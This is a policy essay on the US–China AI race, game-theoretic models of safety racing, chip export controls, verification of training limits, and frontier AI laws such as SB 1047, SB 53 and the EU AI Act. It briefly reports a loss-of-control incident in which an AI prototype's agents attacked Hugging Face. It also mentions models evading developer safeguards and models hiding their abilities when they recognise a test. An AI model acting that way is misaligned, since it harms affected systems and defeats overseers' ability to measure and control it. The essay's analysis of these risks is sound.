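The gap looks smaller when measured by test scores. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These figures are compatible with a lag of several months, because scores bunch together near the top of a test and the last few points can take a long time to gain. The gap may be widening again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models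 may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that it could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output).

The United States has a narrow lead over China in AI, but the evidence that such a lead lasts is much weaker. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years after 1945, a far longer lead than anyone has in AI, and the Soviet Union still caught up.

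The best reason to expect something different is that AI can help build better AI. Suppose a model doubles the speed of research, and the rival gets an equally good one seven months later. In those seven months the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 14. The lag is still seven months, but the gap in ability has doubled, and further doublings would widen it again. The leader might then be able to do something irreversible before the rival caught up, such as disabling the rival's weapons, though nobody knows whether a lead of a few months would be enough.

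### Is caution too expensive?

A country with a seven-month lead could spend three months on safety tests and still be ahead. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models twice in the summer of 2026 and shelved a finished one, yet Chinese models trailed in November. This is some evidence against the idea that any delay would give China the lead, but it shows little about a long national pause, because the pauses were short and other American companies kept working.

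Chinese developers also face rules. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and those whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have had to label AI-generated content. Much of this is censorship, which supports part of Andreessen's description. But his "full stop" goes too far, because the Chinese government also wants AI used widely. In August 2025 it set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, which is close to his advice to drive AI into the economy as fast as possible.

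The 2023 rules exempt systems that a company has not offered to the public, so they would do little about a research prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face. China's example does not prove that its developers are careful about loss of control.

In diplomacy, China has asked for more international governance of AI. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States and 26 other countries, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Such statements are easy to make, and China has an obvious interest in international rules that would loosen American controls on technology. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both countries were still racing to build stronger models while voicing concern about the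 risks. One would expect this if each government feared falling behind more than it feared the risks.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out how such a fear affects safety. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

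A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. Against this, the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

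*s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its safety level alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
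|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The numbers follow from the assumptions and aren't predictions about real companies. With *μ* = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the least capable to the most capable, so teams are strongly tempted to do it. A higher *μ* lowers the risk in every column. The risk rises with enmity and, in most cases, with the number of teams. It also rises when teams know about capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to skip precautions.

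When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety depends on *Δ*, its lead over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ*. Its payoff is then *s* − *Δ*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team prefers to lose as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 if enmity is 1 and 0.4 if enmity is 0.5.

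This supports part of the case for staying ahead of China, since a larger lead leaves more room for caution. But the lead helps only if the leader uses it to be cautious, and an attitude of "we win, they lose" implies high enmity, which removes that room. The race also has more than two competitors. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. American companies would race one another even if China had no AI industry.

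The model exaggerates the danger in some ways, because it assumes that the race has a single finish line and that every precaution slows a team down. Switching on the monitoring system that OpenAI already had before the Hugging Face attack would hardly have delayed anything. The model may also understate the danger, because it assumes that every team knows the true risk. A team that wrongly believed precautions were useless would drop them and win more often.

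### When both sides would accept a limit

A smaller example with two countries shows what an agreement would have to achieve. Suppose each country values winning safely at 100, a safe win by the other at 40, and a disaster at 0. The chance of disaster is 10% if both accept a limit on training, 20% if one races alone, and 40% if both race. A country that races alone always wins the race; otherwise, each is equally likely to win. Each cell gives the expected value to the United States first and to China second.

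| | China accepts the limit | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US accepts the limit** | 63, 63 | 32, 80 |
| **US races** | 80, 32 | 42, 42 |

If both countries accept the limit, each gets 63, which is a 90% chance of avoiding disaster times the average of 100 and 40. But the United States does better by racing, whether China accepts the limit (80 against 63) or races (42 against 32). China is in the same position, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 42 although each would prefer the 63 from accepting the limit together.

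Andreessen's view amounts to setting the chance of disaster to zero. Racing is then still each country's best choice, but each gets 70 whether both race or both accept the limit, so they gain nothing from an agreement. His conclusion is correct if he is right about the technology.

Less hostility can remove the dilemma. If each country values the other's victory at 80 instead of 40, accepting the limit is its best choice whatever the other does. A country with a clear lead is harder to persuade to accept it. If the United States had a four-in-five chance of winning a race, racing would be worth about 53 to it, still less than the 63 it would get from an agreement that gives both countries even odds. But if it thought the chance of disaster in a race was below about 28%, it would prefer to race.

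With verification, a country that cheats might be caught. Suppose inspectors detect a secret training run with probability *d*, early enough for the other side to start racing too. Cheating is then worth 80(1 − *d*) + 42*d*, which is less than 63 if *d* is above 45%. If each country put no value on the other's victory, the threshold would be 70%.

### Selling chips to China

Advanced chips are the part of the race that governments can most easily control, and techno-optimists disagree sharply about who should get them. The United States first restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January through case-by-case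 licences. It also requires applicants to name any remote users in China and some other countries.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that a ban on chip sales to China protects Chinese chipmakers from competition and forces them to improve, while sales keep China dependent on American technology. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, also argues that restrictions speed up China's chip industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied in January 2026 that China will build its own industry "one way or another", and that selling it chips in the meantime only gives it "a big boost" (AsiaOne, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). The House Select Committee on China (2025) disputed Huawei's claim that its best chips rival Nvidia's, a claim some Americans had used to argue for more sales.

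The Chinese government's behaviour since then fits Amodei's view better. Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser who had backed the H200 sales, said within days that China was "rejecting our chips". In August 2026 Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government had restricted purchases. A government that turns away chips to avoid dependence is unlikely to become dependent because it is offered more. Chinese companies still wanted the chips, however. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them in November.

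Huang defended his position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said America should have the newest chips "first and most", but that Nvidia should sell older generations around the world, partly because the sales would bring in taxes to pay for the military. Senator Kevin Cramer asked whether the country should also sell China nuclear missiles. Senator Jim Banks asked why Nvidia had reportedly spent $5 million lobbying against his GAIN AI Act, which would put American customers ahead of Chinese ones. Huang said he did not know the details of the bill (IANS's *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first* (2026)).

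Huang also told the senators that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to "practically zero" in three or four years. The fall reflects both governments' restrictions and Nvidia's own decision in November, so it isn't evidence that Chinese chips are as good as Nvidia's.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, takes the other side, writing that people who decry "China hawks" are "useful idiots" helping to fund America's demise. Tom's Hardware read his remarks as aimed at Huang. According to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business supported measures like Banks's bill. Each company's position suits its business. Nvidia sells chips, Microsoft and Amazon need to buy them, Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Palantir sells to the American military.

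The controls also have gaps. At the hearing Huang publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips into China, after long denying it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had obeyed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Chinese companies could also rent time on chips in other countries instead of buying them, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A rule of 16 November 2026 requires exporters and data centres to check who owns and controls their customers, and requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

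In the racing model, export controls should widen the American lead, leaving more room for caution. They probably also increase hostility between the two sides, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to reduce hostility. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The seven-month gap doesn't show this, because no one knows how large it would have been without the controls.

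### Could anyone verify a limit?

The usual objection to any proposed agreement is that China would cheat and nobody could tell. This has some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which provides for no inspections, and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme to make them. Violations of an AI agreement could be harder still to detect, because code is even easier to hide than biological weapons.

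Training a frontier model is harder to hide because of the chips, buildings and electricity it takes. Akash Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), describe ten ways to detect forbidden training or secret data centres. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and whistleblowers, need no cooperation from the suspected country. Others require inspections of data centres and chip factories, or chips that report their own location and use.

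Finding a data centre doesn't show what its owners are training. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory. The developer would keep a record of its training, and inspectors could check parts of that record against the snapshots. If they didn't match, the developer would have to explain why. The method aims to keep the developer's data and designs confidential, which matters because neither country would let the other copy its best models. The proposal also depends on tracking chips from the factory, so that nobody can assemble a large undeclared stock.

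That last condition is a long way off. Nvidia told senators that Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore under investigation for diverting chips to China, had not wanted it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. If a supplier can't account for its own products, inspectors would start without a reliable count. In a 2023 report comparing AI with nuclear arms control, Mauricio Baker concluded that the problems could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before, but only after substantial preparation. Governments would need secure ways to inspect chips and at least a partial inspection system in place before they needed a full one.

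Better training methods would also gradually weaken a limit. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a fifth each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 4,000 in two years. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres, or the two countries would have to restrict research on efficiency as well, which is much harder to detect by satellite.

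## The case against regulating AI

An agreement with China would work only if each government could bind its own developers. Techno-optimists oppose most such rules, and not only because of China. They argue that the rules rest on a precautionary principle that would have stopped most progress, and that governments should regulate how people use AI, not the models themselves. They also argue that compliance costs protect big companies from small ones, and that fifty different state laws would be unworkable.

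### The precautionary principle

In the manifesto, Andreessen writes that the precautionary principle "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". He calls the principle "deeply immoral" and says that its inventors wanted to stop nuclear power.

Andreessen's history of the precautionary principle is mostly wrong. The principle comes from West German environmental policy in the early 1970s, where it was called *Vorsorge*, or care taken in advance. A 1974 clean-air law required factory operators to limit emissions before anyone had proved exactly what damage each one did. The same government was planning a huge expansion of nuclear power, to at least 45 gigawatts by 1985. An older German law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, comes closest to supporting Andreessen because it made precaution against damage a condition for licensing a reactor, but one of its stated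 aims was to promote nuclear power.

Whether the precautionary principle would have prevented progress depends on the version. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and environmentalists wrote in 1998, contains a strong version, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new activity. Nobody could have proved that fire or aeroplanes were harmless, so Andreessen is partly right about the strong version. But his claim that the principle would have prevented "virtually all progress" is an exaggeration. Since 1962 American drug companies have had to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling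 it. The rule has delayed some good drugs, but medicine has advanced a great deal under it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a better objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side. If a government bans nuclear power for fear of an accident, utilities burn more coal, which also kills people, so the principle forbids the ban as well. It seems to give an answer only when people look at just one of the risks. Sunstein still favours taking protective measures before there is proof of harm when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability, but he wants governments to consider the measures' cost and the new risks they create.

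Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle also applies to Andreessen, who argues that slowing AI leads to deaths and therefore wants proof of danger before anyone slows it. He is applying the same principle to regulation, by requiring people to prove it harmless first.

### What happened to nuclear power

Andreessen calls the failure to build more reactors "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society" of his lifetime. The evidence on deaths gives him considerable support. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, nearly all through air pollution, while nuclear power killed fewer than 0.1. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so one that replaces coal saves about 190 lives annually. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that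 nuclear power had already prevented about 1.8 million deaths.

Closing reactors has had the opposite effect. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues found that Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that higher electricity prices after Japan's shutdowns led to at least 1,280 deaths by 2014, because people heated their homes less. The accident's radiation probably killed fewer people than that.

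The precautionary principle explains little of the American slowdown. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and four in 1975, and they later cancelled every one ordered after 1973. Orders had collapsed several years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but it grew far more slowly after the oil crisis. High interest rates did further damage, since a reactor earns nothing until it is finished. Many of the cancelled plants would have had no customers, so it would be a mistake to count 190 lives a year for each of them.

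Regulation did raise the cost of nuclear plants, especially after 1979, when new rules forced builders to redo finished work. But Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that safety rules only partly explained why the cost of a containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that poor productivity on building sites also contributed. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia had federal loan guarantees and a streamlined licence, but they still opened about seven years late and cost around $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion.

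France makes the manifesto's account even harder to accept. France's state-owned utility built more than 50 reactors from the 1970s to the 1990s, largely to a few standard designs. The country wrote the precautionary principle into its constitution in 2005 and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. The lesson about exaggerated fear holds, and people who want AI rules should take it seriously, but the country that did best at nuclear power relied on central planning, which is on Andreessen's list of enemies.

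### Uses or models?

The computer scientist Andrew Ng compares an AI model to an electric motor, which someone can put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker can't know how it will be used, and a strict rule for motors would make blenders more expensive without doing much about bombs. Ng and many techno-optimists conclude that governments should regulate applications rather than models.

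California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on frontier AI safety, on 29 September 2024 (Governor of California, 2024). R Street Institute's *California’s AI contradiction* quotes his objection that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of the setting.

For many harms, regulating how AI is used is the right approach. Legislators can use employment law to decide whether a program may reject a job applicant, without knowing how the developer trained the model. But rules about use restrain only people willing to obey them, and attackers who use AI to break into networks already ignore the law. A fault in a model can also turn up in thousands of products whose makers couldn't examine its training. Aviation regulators deal with the same problem by certifying jet engines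 as well as aircraft, because an airline can't check the design of a turbine.

Some harm also happens before an AI system has a use to regulate. The prototype behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had no customers, so a law regulating applications would not have covered it.

The European Union first tried to regulate AI by use, and its 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted applications by risk, from spam filters to medical devices. People could use ChatGPT, released in November 2022, for almost any purpose, so it fit no obvious category. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU "scrambled" to add rules for such models.

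Rules for models are hard to apply to downloadable ones, because a developer who publishes a model can't recall it or see what others do with it. SB 1047 would have held the original developer responsible for many modified versions, which gave companies a reason not to publish their models. Anyone who values open models, as Horowitz does, has good reason to object to that part of the bill.

### Little Tech

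In July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* that bad government policies were the greatest threat to start-ups, which they called "Little Tech". They argued that every dominant company begins as a start-up, then tries to keep newcomers out by lobbying for "a wall of laws and regulations", which creates a monopoly or cartel protected by the government.

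Regulation burdens small companies more than large ones because many compliance costs are fixed. If lawyers and safety tests cost $3 million a year, that is 30% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 million but 0.6% for one that brings in $500 million. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites soon cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% and that the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared and that the number of new ones fell by half.

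But the privacy law applied to almost every company that handled personal data, and lawmakers can write narrower laws. When California considered SB 53, the successor to the vetoed bill, a committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the California State Assembly analysis of July 2025. The final law raised the threshold to $500 million for its main duties. Start-ups below it have very little to do, while their largest competitors have to pay for reports and risk assessments, so the fixed cost of this law puts incumbents at a disadvantage.

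Andreessen and Horowitz don't discuss a weakness in the exemption, which is that a company can have vast resources but no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, in which their firm invested, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a frontier model, the largest part of the law would not apply to it. The law may also hurt start-ups indirectly if the developers whose models they build on raise prices or release models later, though nobody has shown that this is happening.

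### Four laws

Opponents have made these arguments about every serious attempt to regulate frontier models. The four most important attempts differ a good deal in what they ask:

| Law | Status | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | A safety plan, a way to shut the model down, yearly outside audits, and no release if the risk of mass harm is unreasonable |
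| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, and notice of serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 | Much the same companies as SB 53 | Similar duties, with notice of incidents within 72 hours |
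| EU AI Act | In force in stages since August 2024 | Makers of general models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations, and makers and users of "high-risk" applications | Tests, security and incident reports for the largest models; quality checks and human oversight for high-risk uses |

**SB 1047.** OpenAI warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive companies out of California, and others called it a threat to start-ups and academic research. Newsom vetoed the bill, so those predictions can't be tested. Eight of California's members of Congress had written to him that the risks behind the bill were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them science fiction, as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September 2026. One of those risks, loss of control, has since occurred, though without the mass deaths that the bill was meant to prevent.

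State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said that compulsory audits could have begun earlier. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who signed the letter, said they did not regret it, and Khanna still thinks this is a job for the federal government.

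Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to the bill he had vetoed a year earlier. It does not require audits or a kill switch. Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law defines catastrophic risks as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's requirements, and a much smaller share for the largest companies.

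Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, warned that SB 53 could squeeze out start-ups and slow innovation because it regulates development. There is no sign of this so far. Developers kept releasing frontier models throughout 2026, and Andreessen Horowitz announced $15 billion in new funds the month the law took effect. But one year of a mild law is a weak test, and no one has measured how many companies would have started without it.

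A more serious criticism is that SB 53 may do too little. In August, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists reportable incidents, including a loss of control that causes injury or major damage to property, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. The agents injured nobody. Evading safeguards counts only outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and the agents were being tested on their ability to attack software. The state therefore had to rely on OpenAI's account and on investigators it had chosen to admit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

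**The RAISE Act.** New York's legislature first passed a stricter version, which would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said the bill would only hurt America while its adversaries raced ahead. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53, with a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The act's duties start in January 2027, so it has no observable effects yet.

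**The EU AI Act.** In June 2023 more than 150 European executives, from companies including Siemens and Airbus, wrote that the planned AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. A month earlier, Sam Altman had said OpenAI might have to leave Europe, but he withdrew the remark within days. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but Meta refused. Meta had also withheld some of its models from Europe in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. Europe lags far behind the United States in AI investment, but it already did before the law existed, so the gap doesn't measure the law's effect.

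The delays are better evidence for the critics. The EU's rules for high-risk applications were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on those dates in May 2026. The rules that the EU had to postpone cover particular uses of AI. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on time in August 2025, perhaps because they apply to few companies and give them more choice in how to comply.

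### Fifty laws or one

A company that sells software across the United States may have to follow the laws of every state where it has customers. Techno-optimists say that this is impossible for AI and want Congress to preempt state laws, which it can do because the US Constitution places federal law above state law. Congress could set a minimum that states may add to (a floor), but companies would have a single set of rules only if it barred states from going further (a ceiling).

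At the end of 2026, three states have comprehensive laws on frontier models. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York and Illinois took much of their approach from California's SB 53, and CSIS sees a similar consensus forming abroad. Where the laws differ, a company can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. Compliance becomes impossible only when one state requires what another forbids, and no such conflict has emerged between these laws.

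The patchwork of state laws is a bigger problem for AI applications. States have long had their own rules on hiring, insurance and lending, and a small company that sells hiring software may have to deal with many of them. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in 2024 and postponed it the following year after businesses complained that it was unworkable. Following the second argument against regulation would therefore worsen the problem described in the fourth. If governments regulated only uses, companies would face more state laws than they do under rules for a handful of developers.

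There is also a democratic objection to state laws. If every developer follows the strictest state's law, Californians set the rules for Texans, who have no vote in California. But when one state tries out a rule, other states can learn from its mistakes, which is difficult once Congress has set one rule for the whole country. The objection would also be stronger if Congress had passed its own law and the states were undermining it.

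Congress has come close to preempting state AI laws without setting federal rules to replace them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican governors objected, as did child-safety groups and musicians who wanted protection against imitations of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

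President Trump tried another way on 11 December 2025, with an executive order. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. It could argue that a state may not regulate commerce beyond its borders, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023 when it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs that mostly affected farmers in other states. Newsom's office replied to the order the same day with a statement titled *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California, 2025).

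In March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation, which Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) called a "wish list" for a divided Congress. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at hacking. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration had spent months dismissing such dangers, and that its AI policy had mainly been to try to override state safety laws. After the announcement, Bullock writes, the administration's statements and actions changed remarkably.

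The bills have changed as well:

- **June 2026:** The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would require companies with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. It would also block state laws that specifically regulate model development for three years, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Bullock considered it the best federal framework so far but, because of the preemption, "net-negative as written". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it displaces (ArcaMax).
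- **July 2026:** The first version of the FRONTIER Act proposed uniform standards to avoid a patchwork, with duties that grow with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).
- **September 2026:** A coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding federal standards and a floor under state laws (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).
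- **December 2026:** Three major proposals are before Congress, and none of them overrides stronger state laws.

In eighteen months, the main proposals in Congress went from blocking state laws without replacing them to adding federal rules on top of them.

### Counting operations

Nearly all of these rules need a way to pick out the most capable models. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs while training a model. A common estimate for the first and usually largest stage of training is

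operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of pieces of text it learns from. A model with 300 billion such values and 30 trillion pieces of text would take about 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly half of California's threshold. For models that use only some of their values at a time, *N* counts just those.

Training compute has advantages as a measure. A developer knows the figure before it releases a model and often before training starts. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The threshold also spares small companies because compute is expensive. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million.

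On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, counting the later stages of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes a passage saying that "in many cases they used considerably less". SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have required a report on most of these releases. Newsom anticipated this problem in 2024, when he wrote in his veto message for SB 1047 that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

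As training methods improve, models need less compute to reach a given ability, so a fixed compute threshold lets through more and more capable models. If the compute needed fell to a third each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The same improvements would weaken a compute limit agreed with China.

A fixed compute threshold also catches more models as developers buy more chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. A fixed threshold can therefore catch many ordinary models while missing some of the most capable ones. The paper found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would catch a steadier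 14 to 16 models a year. But this would still miss capable models from a developer with unusually efficient methods.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because the rule relied only on a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. California's officials did not give that reason. If McCandlish is right, his explanation weakens Wiener's claim about SB 1047, which used the same threshold and would have kept it until 2027.

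Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most companies, since he believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. But if training methods improved threefold each year, the lower threshold would offset only about two years of progress. It also corresponds to about $14 million of computing at the prices above, which many start-ups can afford. Lowering the threshold without a revenue test therefore makes the Little Tech argument much stronger.

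In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed rules that would apply to developers based on their spending on AI research, regardless of the size of any one model. The rules would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, and experiments that a company never releases.

Another option is to measure ability directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and considers loss an excellent research tool. But loss is measured before the second stage, in which models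 learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Tests of dangerous skills come closer to what regulators want to know, though a model that recognises a test may hide its abilities.

Techno-optimists can fairly say that this shows how quickly technical rules go out of date. It is a good argument against writing one number into a law and never updating it. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend new definitions as the technology changes.

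### The regulators' case and the bills before Congress

In September 2026 Newsom declared that California's laws prove that growth is "fully compatible with appropriate guardrails" (State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026)). He noted in the order that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. But his office used the same figure when he signed SB 53 in 2025, so it doesn't show what happened after the law took effect. It shows at most that a state with an active legislature can also have a large AI industry.

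*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) makes a more careful defence. Policymakers who act early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so they choose their own precautions, but they must disclose them, and public bodies gain some power to check. Such a law is easier to justify than a ban because it is useful even if the danger turns out to be small. It also addresses Andreessen's complaint that people who fear AI lack evidence. But the state learns only what the law makes companies report, as the Hugging Face case showed.

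California has begun to go further. In September, Newsom signed a law to certify independent organisations that can review models for safety risks. He also ordered state agencies to draft new rules, including a version of the kill switch he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). In November, his office published next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

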